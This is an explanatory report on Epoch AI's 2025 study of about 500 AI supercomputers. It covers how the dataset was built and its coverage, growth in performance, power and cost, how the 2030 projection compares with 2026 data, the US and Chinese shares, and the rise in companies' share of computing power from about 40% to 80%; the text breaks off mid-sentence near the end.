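# Epoch AI's 2025 study of AI supercomputers and the shift from public to private ownership

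## What the study measured and how its dataset was built

An AI supercomputer is a large installation of specialised chips that companies, governments or universities use to train and run artificial intelligence models. In April 2025, Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim published *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a study of about 500 such systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Their best-known finding is that companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. They also measured how fast the largest systems were growing, and found that about three quarters of the dataset's computing power was in the United States.

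Pilz was at Georgetown University. Sanders and Rahman worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects public data on AI development and hosts the study's dataset. Heim had ties to both Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research group. The authors also presented a workshop version of *Trends in AI Supercomputers* at ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference.

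### Why existing lists did not serve

Before Epoch AI's study, anyone studying supercomputers mostly relied on the Top500, a ranking begun in 1993. Owners submit their machines voluntarily, and Pilz and colleagues argue that cloud companies have little reason to do so because the required test takes machines and engineers away from paid AI work. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022, presumably to attract less attention from American sanctions officials.

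The Top500 is also poorly suited to comparing AI supercomputers because it ranks machines on LINPACK, a benchmark that solves linear equations with 64-bit numbers, while AI work uses much shorter ones. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar LINPACK scores of 5.6 × 10¹⁷ and 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. But with 8-bit numbers, Eagle can reach 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and Fugaku only 4.3 × 10¹⁸, because Fugaku has no chips built for low-precision arithmetic.

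Better data existed, but it was behind paywalls. Firms such as SemiAnalysis and The Information sell access to databases of AI supercomputers, and Omdia sells counts of chip shipments. The databases contain little historical data because customers want to know about the current market, and the firms usually don't disclose their methods or sources.

### Compute, precision and H100-equivalents

In AI, "compute" means the computing power used to train or run models. Most of that work is multiplying large grids of numbers, and AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU, are processors with circuits dedicated to it. The usual measure of speed is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a system can perform each second.

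That number depends on precision, which is how many bits the chip uses to store each value. Pilz and colleagues compare high and low precision to writing a sum of money to the last cent and rounding it to the nearest billion dollars. Lower-precision values take less memory and computation, so the same chip can process more of them per second. AI developers mostly trained with 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, moved to 16-bit late in that decade, and have since been moving to 8-bit.

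The study bases its trends on performance in 16-bit arithmetic, which 92% of the analysed systems support. Using each system's fastest format would have overstated the training performance of machines from the early 2020s that offered 8-bit arithmetic before developers commonly trained with it. However, the 16-bit figures leave out any performance companies gained by switching to 8-bit.

Another unit, the H100-equivalent, expresses a system's performance as the number of H100 chips that would match it. The study calculates the unit in two ways. In most sections, it divides a system's best performance in any of the three formats by the H100's 8-bit speed, but in its projections to 2030 it divides 16-bit performance by the H100's 16-bit speed. Frontier, the American government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, is rated at 14,566 H100-equivalents by the 16-bit method and 7,283 in the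 dataset, because its chips are no faster at 8 bits than at 16. Epoch AI recommends treating the unit as a rough "sense" of size, and trusting it less for systems from before about 2021.

All these figures are theoretical maximums, calculated by multiplying the manufacturer's advertised speed per chip by the number of chips. Real performance also depends on networking and software. Pilz and colleagues cite an assessment by SemiAnalysis that AMD's MI300X is less useful than the H100 for large-scale training, although its advertised speed is higher. Arithmetic speed also doesn't predict performance well for inference, which means running finished models for users. Nvidia's H20 has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but matches it on some inference work because its memory is fast.

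### What counts as an AI supercomputer

The dataset includes only systems that contain AI chips, are on one continuous campus, and, when they started operating, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time. The authors identified AI chips using an existing catalogue of machine-learning hardware. They also counted an unlisted chip if it supported AI number formats, had dedicated matrix circuits and fast memory, and was used to train a model in Epoch AI's list of notable models.

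The 1% threshold rises as hardware improves. It was below 1,000 H100-equivalents until August 2024 and had reached 2,000 by March 2025, after the company xAI expanded its Colossus system in Memphis to 200,000 chips. A fixed threshold would have either excluded almost every system in 2019 or included many minor ones in 2025.

Pilz and colleagues chose the one-campus rule as a compromise. They considered counting only chips within a single building, but operators link chips across neighbouring buildings. They also considered a fixed radius of two or five miles, but they mostly lacked the exact locations this required. The most principled option would have been to count any set of chips capable of training a large model together, regardless of distance. That requires details of the network between sites, which owners almost never publish. The one-campus rule splits up some real training systems,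 since Google and OpenAI have both reportedly spread single training runs over several campuses.

The authors did not require proof of a fast internal network either. They counted chips that could support large-scale training even if the existing network might not yet allow it, because an owner can add a fast network later for roughly 10–20% of the system's cost.

### Collecting the data

The authors first searched Google through its programming interface, running queries such as "AI supercomputer", "GPU cluster" and "H100 cluster" for consecutive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025 and keeping the top 10 to 30 results for each. They added year-by-year searches for individual countries. These searches produced more than 20,000 web pages. The authors used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to extract the names of any systems from each page, along with the number and type of their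 chips. After merging duplicates, they had about 2,500 candidates.

The authors then checked the candidates by hand and used the AI search service Perplexity to find further sources. Other entries came from the Top500, Epoch AI's list of notable models, MLPerf benchmark results, and a marketplace for rented chips. Top500 entries often give the number of processor cores but not the number of chips, so the authors calculated chip counts by dividing by the known number of cores per chip. They tested this method on machines whose chip counts they already had. An Epoch AI staff member rechecked more than 500 key entries, concentrating on unusually large systems, outliers, and most of the Chinese systems.

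Two Chinese-language analysts searched separately for systems in mainland China and Hong Kong. The authors withhold the method and the names of the systems because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports later lost their content or became sources of malware. The public file rounds Chinese values to one significant figure, which can change a value by up to a third. Epoch AI may show the full data to trusted researchers, but other readers cannot verify the Chinese entries.

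The rest of the dataset also required a lot of judgement. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advertised clusters of "more than 4,000" chips, which had to be converted into a specific number. Start dates are usually the date of the first public report, so they are probably a few weeks to a few months late. Because the search queries named three Nvidia chips (the V100, A100 and H100), the search may have found systems with those chips somewhat more easily than others.

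### From 825 entries to 470

The full dataset had 825 entries when the authors analysed it. They removed 355 in five steps:

| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---:|---:|
| Too small (85) or otherwise outside the definition (14) | 99 | 726 |
| Possible duplicate | 92 | 634 |
| Not clearly on a single site | 36 | 598 |
| Details too uncertain | 15 | 583 |
| Planned, but not operating by March 2025 | 113 | 470 |

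The authors aimed to flag an entry as a duplicate only if they saw more than a 25% chance that it repeated another, so they probably removed some genuine systems along with the duplicates. The planned systems would contain about 920,000 H100s, more than the 830,000 in all operational systems combined.

Of the 470 remaining systems, 389 began operating in 2019 or later. The authors estimated growth rates from a much smaller group, the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they began operating between January 2019 and March 2025. They fitted trend lines to these systems' performance, chip count, power and cost.

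The shares by sector and country use all 470 systems, including the 81 from before 2019. For each date, the authors add up the performance of the systems then in the dataset, dropping an older entry once its upgraded successor starts running. An unreported mid-sized company cluster therefore lowers the companies' calculated share but does not affect the growth rates. Companies tend to publicise only their largest systems, so the shares depend more than the growth rates do on the data that is hardest to find.

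### How much of the world it covers

Pilz and colleagues estimate that the dataset covers 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity as of early 2025. They based this estimate on comparisons with four outside sources, most of them rough.

One way the study checked its coverage was to compare its chip counts with estimates of total production. Press and analyst reports suggest that Nvidia had made between 2.5 and 4.5 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2024. The study puts its coverage of these chips at 20–37%, although its own count of 830,000 implies 18–33%. Coverage is about 12% for Nvidia's older A100 and under 4% for Google's TPUs. Across all chip types with a usable estimate, the dataset includes 1.2 million of some 9.6 to 13.1 million chips, or 9–12.5%. Some of the missing chips may be in systems that are too small to qualify or not yet running, so coverage of qualifying systems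 could be a little higher.

Coverage by company is just as uneven. The dataset includes 149,000 of the 350,000 H100s that Meta reportedly owned, about 43%, but only 5% of Google's and none of Apple's estimated 180,000. The study lists AWS coverage as 10% in the summary of its limitations but as zero in the detailed comparison. Average coverage across eight large companies is about 15%.

For China, the study compared its dataset with an estimate of total national 16-bit performance from IDC, a market research firm. The dataset's share of that total ranged from 10% in 2023 to 20% in 2024. IDC's total includes computing power that would not meet the study's definition, so these shares may also slightly understate coverage.

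Finally, the study compared its dataset with the 25 largest known training runs. The dataset has a plausible machine for 12 of them. Three of those 12 are weak evidence of coverage, because the authors knew of the machine only from reports of the training run. For three others, they had a system that fitted the description but no confirmation that the developer had used it.

The 10–20% figure is a reasonable summary of average coverage, but coverage ranges from nothing to over 40%. Epoch AI describes the overall distribution as "broadly representative", but that cannot be true for individual companies or chip types. Pilz and colleagues decline to analyse either, though they do analyse sectors and countries. Many of the largest known gaps, such as Google's TPUs and the chips of Apple and AWS, are in the private sector, which matters for the ownership finding.

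### What became of the dataset

Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) first presented the dataset as *AI Supercomputers*. Epoch AI renamed it *GPU Clusters* (2025) between late July and early September 2025. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip. Epoch AI explained that many of these clusters do work unrelated to AI, or lack the networks that the most demanding AI work needs. The new name is more accurate, since some of the study's "AI supercomputers" may have done little AI work.

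Epoch AI has made small changes to the rules while maintaining the dataset. According to its *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), the moving threshold stops at the end of 2024, and later systems need only match 1,000 H100s. Epoch AI also lowered the allowance for servers and networking in its power estimates from 2.03 times the chips' power to 1.82. The filtered file has grown from 470 records to 482.

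Epoch AI last updated the dataset on 13 March 2026 and has since marked it as deprecated. Its current page, *AI Supercomputers*, still gives coverage as 10–20% as of March 2025 and has no later estimate. The page directs readers to a newer database of AI data centres, which Epoch AI launched in November 2025 with 13 American sites (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). Researchers on that project study satellite images and building permits, and estimate a site's capacity partly from the size of its cooling equipment, so they depend less on what owners announce.

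The newer database had 86 sites by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. With few exceptions, the database includes only data centres that opened in 2024 or later, so it cannot show who owned AI computing power in 2019.

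## Growth in performance, power and cost, and the American and Chinese shares

Pilz and colleagues found that performance grew faster than cost or power among the 57 leading systems.

| Leading systems, 2019 to March 2025 | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval | Doubling time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Performance (16-bit) | 2.5× | 2.4–2.7× | 9 months |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 1.5–1.8× | 18 months |
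| Performance per chip | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7× | 18 months |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× | 1.8–2.1× | 13 months |
| Power | 2.0× | 1.6–2.2× | 12 months |
| Performance per watt | 1.34× | 1.25–1.43× | 28 months |

The doubling time is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For performance, this is 0.693 ÷ 0.916 = 0.76 years, or about nine months.

Larger systems and faster chips contributed about equally to this growth. The number of chips per system and the performance per chip each grew about 1.6× a year, which combines to roughly 2.5×. AI chips in general improved by only about 1.38× a year at 16-bit precision. Chip performance in the leading systems rose faster because their owners mostly bought the best chips available, moving from Nvidia's V100 to the A100 and then the H100.

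Newer chips also did more work per watt, so a system of fixed performance needed about 25% less power each year. Better cooling and power conversion contributed less than 5% a year. These savings were too small to offset the growth in performance. Performance grew 2.5× a year and energy efficiency 1.34×, which implies that power grew about 1.9× a year, close to the measured 2.0×.

The largest company systems also grew fast enough to explain the growth in computing used to train the largest AI models. Their best performance in any number format grew about 3.0× a year, while the largest training runs became 1.4× longer each year. Multiplying the two gives 4.2× a year, which matches an earlier estimate of growth in training compute.

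### From Summit to Colossus

In January 2019, the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It had 27,648 V100 chips, needed 13 MW of power and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. In March 2025, the leader was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 H100 and H200 chips, needed about 300 MW and had an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion.

Colossus had seven times as many chips as Summit, and each was about eight times as fast, so its 16-bit performance was 57 times higher. It needed 23 times as much power and cost 35 times as much. (One footnote in the study gives Summit's performance as ten times too high, which would make Colossus only about six times as fast.)

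A 57-fold increase over a little more than six years is about 1.9× a year, well below the study's 2.5×. The lower rate follows only the record holder, while Pilz and colleagues fitted theirs to every system that entered the world's top ten. Summit was unusually large for its time, and many of the systems that entered the top ten soon afterwards were much smaller.

Pilz and colleagues started the trend in 2019 because they considered their earlier data too limited to use. They found several systems from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trend, and including them would probably lower the growth rate for chip numbers. They don't know whether these systems remained the largest until 2021 or whether the dataset is missing bigger ones. The confidence intervals don't account for this uncertainty, since they reflect only the scatter among the systems included.

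The performance record rose sevenfold in the five years to June 2024, then eightfold in the next nine months because of Colossus.

### How the authors estimated power and cost

Owners had reported the power requirement of only 15% of the systems. For the rest, Pilz and colleagues used this formula:

power = number of chips × maximum power per chip × server overhead × building overhead

The server overhead, 2.03, covers processors, network switches and storage. The building overhead covers cooling and losses in power conversion, and falls from 1.22 in 2019 to 1.10 in 2025. An H100 uses up to 700 W, so the calculation for Colossus is:

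200,000 × 700 W × 2.03 × 1.10 ≈ 312 MW

The study rounds this to 300 MW, roughly the average electricity use of 250,000 American households. The figure is a peak requirement, and actual consumption is usually lower.

The formula works fairly well. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the figures owners had published, although correlation alone would not reveal estimates that were all too high or too low by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) gives a later estimate of 278 MW for the same 200,000 chips, counting only "IT power", which covers the computing equipment but not the cooling. The study's formula gives 284 MW on that basis. The building overhead is less certain. In a separate analysis of AI power use, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to estimate a whole facility's needs, which would put Colossus at 350 MW.

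The cost estimates are much rougher. Where no reported cost was available, the authors calculated:

hardware cost = chip price × number of chips × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

The factor of 1.64 covers the rest of each server, and 1.23 covers the network between servers. The final factor is a 15% discount for bulk buyers. Together, the three factors add 71% to the price of the chips. A total of $7 billion for Colossus therefore implies that its chips cost about $20,000 each.

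The formula leaves out the building, power generation, electricity and maintenance. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate of $11.7 million per megawatt for the building, which would add about $3.5 billion for Colossus. The resulting total of $10.5 billion matches Epoch AI's later figure for the site's capital cost.

Epoch AI expects the true hardware cost to be within a factor of about three of its estimate in 90% of cases. For Colossus, that means from about $2 billion to more than $20 billion. The estimates are uncertain partly because suppliers rarely publish wholesale chip prices and Google doesn't sell its TPUs. Discounts also introduce error. Summit's buyers reportedly got close to 50% off their GPUs, and companies have historically paid 1.5 to 2 times as much for chips as American national laboratories. Most of the reported costs come from public systems, so some of the measured growth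 in cost may reflect the change from government buyers to companies that paid more.

### The projection to 2030

Pilz and colleagues projected the trends forward by applying the yearly growth rates to Colossus. By June 2030, the leading system would have about 2 million chips, use hardware costing $200 billion, and need 9 GW of power. Its 16-bit performance would be 2 × 10²² FLOP/s, or 20 million H100-equivalents. They call the method "simplistic" and note that using only the faster growth rates of company systems would give higher figures.

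Epoch AI expected the supply of chips to be sufficient for a system with 2 million chips in 2030. Earlier research suggested that production could grow by 1.3× to 2× a year, which would yield 7.4 million to 144 million chips in 2030. The system would use between 1% and 27% of that output. Funding also seemed attainable. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and Amazon's AWS more than $100 billion, while OpenAI had announced up to $500 billion over four years for its Stargate project.

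Power looked harder to obtain. Nine gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, and in early 2025 nobody had publicly reported a data-centre campus above 1 GW. To get that much power in one place, a company would need permits and scarce electrical equipment, and might face local opposition. The authors thought 2 GW in 2028 was feasible, but expected the power shortage to push companies towards spreading training runs over several sites. The size of the largest single system would then become a poorer measure of what a company can train.

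### Testing the projection for June 2026

The study's first projection was for June 2026, which has now passed: 300,000 chips, 600 MW and $14 billion. These numbers are slightly too low by the study's own method, because they match one year of growth from March 2025 instead of 15 months. The table below adds a projection that uses all 15 months, and compares both with the two largest sites by power in Epoch AI's data for June 2026.

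| | Study's projection | Same rates over 15 months | Colossus 2, 15 June 2026 | New Carlisle, 3 June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chips | 300,000 | 360,000 | about 440,000 | about 1.1 million |
| H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 630,000 | 1,112,000 | 686,000 |
| Power | 600 MW | 710 MW | 946 MW (IT only) | 910 MW (IT only) |
| Cost | $14bn | $16bn | $35.8bn (capital cost) | $34.5bn (capital cost) |

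Colossus 2 is a newer site in Memphis that belongs to SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. Its figures come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), which combines satellite images with chip numbers from a company filing. The other site, in Indiana, contains Amazon's own Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) doesn't give a chip count for June, but Amazon had reported about 500,000 chips when the site had 300,000 H100-equivalents, and applying the same ratio to June gives an estimate of about 1.1 million chips. Chip counts are therefore a poor way to compare sites that use different hardware.

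The projection was too low on every measure. Colossus 2's power already exceeds 600 MW without cooling, and Epoch AI's usual allowances for cooling would bring the total to between 1.1 and 1.3 GW. IT power at the leading site grew 3.4-fold in about 16 months from the original Colossus's 278 MW, compared with about 2.5-fold at the study's rate.

The cost comparison adds little to the power comparison. The study counted only hardware costs, while Epoch AI's later figures cover total capital cost. The later figures also come to about $38 million per megawatt of IT power for both Colossus sites and New Carlisle, so a site that exceeds the power projection will almost automatically exceed the cost projection.

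Estimation error alone probably doesn't explain the result. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives an IT power estimate about an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Dividing Colossus 2's figure by 1.4 still leaves 676 MW. The exact date of its expansion doesn't matter much either, since Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus site had already reached 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May.

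A more serious problem is that a data centre may contain several separate systems. Colossus 2 opened in stages and serves SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Counted as a separate system, its June expansion of 220,000 chips had about 556,000 H100-equivalents and 456 MW of IT power. Its performance would then be above the study's projection, but its chip count and power would be below. However, the study also counted whole campuses without requiring proof that all the chips worked together, so using the full site is closer to its definition.

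Longer data series also suggest that growth at the largest sites has been at least as fast as the study projected. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site doubled every seven months from August 2024, or 3.3× a year. This trend is based on only ten record-setting observations, and simulations that allowed for data errors gave rates from 2.3× to 5.1× a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the record for IT power was doubling every ten months, or about 2.3× a year.

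Power constraints haven't stopped this growth so far. Colossus 2 had reached 1,246 MW of IT power by late November 2026, according to Epoch AI, above the 1 GW the study projected for June 2027. To get power quickly, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there.

The later projections look less secure. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's November ranking, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028, in line with the study's projection of 2 GW for that year. For June 2029, however, the study projects 5 GW and 8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) projects only 2,064 MW and 5.2 million H100-equivalents for the Hyperion site at the end of 2029.

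That doesn't yet refute the 9 GW figure for 2030. Epoch AI lists planned sites only after construction has started, and some large sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. Plans also change. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records a cut in the projected capacity of a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents in October 2026. But to reach 9 GW on one campus by mid-2030, companies would have to start building far larger sites soon.

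### The American and Chinese shares

The United States' share of the dataset's 16-bit performance rose from about 70% in early 2019 to about 75% in March 2025, while China's fell from about 20% to about 15%. Britain, Germany and Japan, which used to be important in public supercomputing, now have small shares.

China's share appears to have risen to about 40% at the start of 2022 before falling again, but Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether this peak was real or a result of low coverage. Sunway OceanLight supplied almost a third of the Chinese performance in the dataset at the end of 2021, and the researchers were also unsure whether its processors counted as AI chips. Without this machine, China's share would have been about 30%. The dataset's coverage of China was no higher than usual in those years, so if the remaining peak is not real, the most likely cause is missing systems in other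 countries.

The size of the American lead in 2025 depends on the unit:

| March 2025 | 16-bit FLOP/s | H100-equivalents |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States | 9.1 × 10²⁰ | 850,000 |
| China | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 110,000 |
| European Union | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ | 50,000 |
| US lead over China | 4.8 times | 7.7 times |
| US lead over the EU | 16 times | 17 times |

In the study's text, the American total is "almost 9 times larger" than China's, which matches neither column. The columns differ because the H100-equivalents here are based on the H100's 8-bit speed, which halves the H100-equivalent count of chips that are no faster at 8 bits than at 16. China's total falls from about 190,000 by the 16-bit method to 110,000, while the American total falls only from 920,000 to 850,000. This suggests that Chinese systems contained more chips that gain little from 8-bit arithmetic. The lower ratio is a better guide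 to 16-bit training, and the higher ratio is better for work that can use 8-bit numbers.

Pilz and colleagues attribute the American lead to the shift from scientific machines to commercial ones. American companies already dominated cloud computing, with AWS, Microsoft and Google holding 68% of the world market in 2019. American companies had also helped develop 338 of the 476 notable AI models in Epoch AI's list and trained 18 of the 25 largest. The United States also leads in chip design and has used export controls to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Pilz and colleagues expected the lead to last at least another six years, but saw power shortages, foreign government investment and Chinese competition as possible threats.

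These shares describe where the machines are, which may differ from who owns or uses them. Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle, but Anthropic uses them. The Emirati company G42 owns the planned Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, and OpenAI is the intended user. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which a count of machines in China would miss. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) ("China gets round US sanctions through the cloud"), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts this remote access at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

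### Later estimates of the national shares

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These figures come from Epoch AI's data on chip imports, so they depend much less on which owners publicise their systems. They cover a different period and include chips outside large systems, but they support the study's estimate for the United States. The study's 15% estimate for China may be somewhat high, at least for the years since 2022.

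The world's total stock of computing capacity is also growing quickly, and Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the capacity added each quarter has grown by about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023. The 2.5× happens to match the study's growth rate for leading systems, but it measures new capacity worldwide.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents and its IT power at 170 MW. That is 18% of Colossus 2's power in June, so Huawei's site has about 40% as much computing capacity per megawatt as Colossus 2.

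Cottier and Bye blame American export controls for Huawei's weaker and less efficient chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will also produce only roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Using Horinger for comparison may overstate the gap between the two countries' largest sites, however. According to Epoch AI's June data, Alibaba's site at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100-equivalents, or 12% of Colossus 2's capacity that month.

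## How the private share rose from 40% to 80%, and how solid the finding is

Pilz and colleagues classified the systems as private, public or mixed. Private systems belong to a company, and public ones belong to a government body or a university. Mixed systems either have owners from both sectors or are company projects that got more than 25% of their funding from a government.

Companies' share of the dataset's 16-bit performance rose from just under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in March 2025. The public share fell from about 60% to about 15%, which leaves roughly 5% for mixed systems. The study's summary gives the public share as "below 20%", and the workshop version by Pilz and colleagues gives it as 20%, perhaps because that figure is rounded or includes the mixed systems. If each system's performance is measured in its fastest number format instead of at 16 bits, the private share in 2025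 is about 85%.

The finding holds even without Colossus, which had about 16% of the dataset's 16-bit performance in March 2025, about as much as all the public systems together. Excluding it would lower the private share only to about 76%.

The definition of "private" is more of a problem for China, because it doesn't distinguish state-owned companies from others. On a literal reading, a machine that belongs to a state-owned telecoms group is private. But China had only about 15% of the dataset's performance, so even if every Chinese system were counted as public, companies elsewhere would own at least 65%.

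### Why company systems pulled ahead

The 16-bit performance of the leading private systems grew 2.7× a year (90% confidence interval 2.5–2.9×), and that of the leading public systems grew 1.9× (1.6–2.2×). If the two sectors had the same growth rate, a gap at least this large would appear about 2% of the time (p = 0.022). The comparison excludes mixed systems.

The gap comes from the number of chips. The table gives the growth rates that Pilz and colleagues estimated when they ranked systems by their fastest number format:

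| Leading systems, growth per year | Private | Public |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number of chips | 1.83× | 1.11× |
| Performance per chip | 1.65× | 1.75× |
| Hardware cost | 2.05× | 1.38× |
| Power | 2.16× | 1.31× |

Public owners' chips improved at least as fast as companies' chips. But the confidence interval for growth in public chip numbers runs from 0.89× to 1.38×, so the leading public systems may not have gained any chips. Chip numbers also grew faster in private systems under the other measures of performance. At 8-bit precision, where the trend begins only in July 2021, performance per chip grew 1.48× a year in both sectors, while chip numbers grew 2.14× in private systems and 1.20× in public ones. At 16-bit precision, the confidence interval for growth in chip numbers ends at 1.50× for public systems and starts at 1.66× for private ones.

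Over six years, growth of 1.83× a year multiplies the number of chips by 38, while growth of 1.11× doesn't quite double it. Individual machines fit this pattern. Summit's successor, Frontier, had only about 10,000 more chips than Summit, while Colossus had about 170,000 more.

Governments fell behind because they spent less, and there is no sign that they spent badly. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, was the largest known public system in March 2025. It had 22% of Colossus's performance for about 9% of the cost ($600 million against an estimated $7 billion), or about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar. The comparison is rough because the cost of Colossus is an estimate. The discounts that national laboratories get would help explain the difference.

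Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference in spending to the machines' purposes. In 2019, the largest systems were government machines such as Summit and Sierra, which served many scientific fields. Then investors saw from models such as GPT-3 that AI could make money and paid for larger systems, which produced better models and attracted more investment. Governments also tend to build only a few machines for research, while a large technology company may build dozens to train its models and serve millions of users.

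### A smaller share of a much larger total

The fall in the public share doesn't mean that public computing power shrank. Epoch AI calculates that the total capacity of public systems grew 1.8× a year, against 2.7× for private ones. Suppose that companies start with 40 units of capacity and the public sector with 60, and ignore the mixed systems. After six years:

private: 40 × 2.7⁶ ≈ 15,500 units

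public: 60 × 1.8⁶ ≈ 2,040 units

At the published growth rates of 2.7× a year for private capacity and 1.8× for public, public capacity grew 34-fold, but its share fell from 60% to about 12%. The reported share is about 15%, and rounding explains most of the difference. Growth rates of 2.66× and 1.84×, which round to the published figures, would give a public share of about 14%.

Total private capacity grew at about the same rate as the largest private systems. It should have grown faster if companies had also been adding more and more systems, so the dataset contains little evidence for the "dozens of systems" part of the explanation. That part may still be true, because companies seldom announce their smaller systems.

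Data on chip production suggest that private growth has recently been faster than 2.7× a year. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of chips from all the major designers has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022. That estimate doesn't depend on owners announcing their systems, but it covers a later period than the ownership study, so both rates could be right.

### What uneven coverage does to the result

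The 40% and 80% are shares of the computing capacity in Epoch AI's dataset, which covers only a fraction of the world total, though Epoch AI also presents them as shares of "global AI computing capacity". Pilz and colleagues say their dataset probably covers government systems much better than company systems, because governments are more open about their projects. They still consider the shift reliable because it is "a large and robust effect across our entire dataset". This defence is weak because a bias in what owners disclose would also affect the entire dataset.

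A simple calculation shows how much such a bias could matter. Dividing a sector's capacity in the dataset by the fraction that the dataset covers gives an estimate of the sector's true capacity. The coverage rates in this table are invented, because nobody has measured coverage by sector. The calculation also leaves out mixed systems.

| Assumed coverage (invented) | True private share, 2019 | True private share, 2025 | Change in private-to-public ratio |
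|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal in both sectors | 40% | 84% | 8× |
| 60% of public, 12% of private | 77% | 96% | 8× |
| 60% of public, private rising from 6% to 12% | 87% | 96% | 4× |

The second row assumes that the 2019 dataset captures 12% of private capacity and 60% of public capacity. Its 40 private units then represent 40 ÷ 0.12 = 333 real ones, and its 60 public units represent 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100. Companies would already have owned 77% of the total in 2019, and would own 96% in 2025. The assumed rates imply overall coverage of about 14% in 2025, within the study's estimate of 10–20%.

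If this row were correct, the dataset would understate companies' share in both years but overstate its rise, which would be 19 percentage points instead of 44. The eightfold growth in the ratio of private to public capacity would still hold, because the dataset would understate that ratio by the same factor in both years.

Pilz and colleagues suggest that their data "may even underestimate this shift" because companies publish less about their systems than governments do. For that reason, the private share in 2025 is probably above 80%. But the study would underestimate the change in the ratio of private to public only if its coverage of companies had fallen relative to its coverage of governments over the period.

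Some evidence suggests the opposite happened, as in the table's third row. The 2019 shares depend on systems that began operating earlier, and the authors used about 80% fewer search terms for 2016 to 2018 than for later years. They also took systems from Top500 lists going back to 2014, where government machines are well represented. Early company systems were therefore easier to miss than early public ones. Coverage also seems better for Nvidia's H100 and H200 than for the older A100.

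Other evidence suggests that the dataset's coverage of companies has fallen. It contains few of the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own use, although Epoch AI estimates that the two companies account for much of the world's non-Nvidia computing capacity. If their share of the total has grown since 2019, the dataset has been missing more and more private capacity.

Coverage alone could explain the whole eightfold change only if coverage of companies had risen eightfold relative to coverage of governments, for example from 1.5% to 12%. The coverage checks show no sign of a change that large. The shift towards companies is therefore very likely real, and their true share in 2025 was probably above 80%. The 2019 figure of 40% is the least reliable of those published, and companies may already have owned most AI computing power by then.

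Research on who trains AI models shows a similar change. Pilz and colleagues cite Besiroglu and colleagues, who found that academic institutions' share of large machine-learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. Much of that decline could have happened before 2019, which would fit a higher private share at the start of the study period.

### Owners, operators and users

The three classes describe who owns a system, which may differ from who uses it. Universities and government agencies can rent private systems through cloud services, but renting more than a few thousand chips is often too expensive for academics. Companies also use public systems. Mistral, a French AI company, probably trained its Mistral Large model on Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy.

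The owner is sometimes hard to identify. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the planned later phases of the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, but its note on the site quotes a report that Oracle would lease the system from someone else and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. All the named parties are companies, so the system is private whichever of them counts as the owner.

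Some of the largest projects planned outside the United States are harder to class as public or private. Epoch AI classes a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, a 1 GW site in France and the systems of the Saudi company Humain as mixed. If these projects go ahead, the mixed class could become much more important than it was in 2025, and a simple division into public and private would describe ownership less well.

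Later estimates of use show how little of their own hardware some of the main AI developers have. Epoch AI launched one online tool in 2026 for estimates of who owns AI chips, and another in September for estimates of who uses them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for five developers at the end of 2025:

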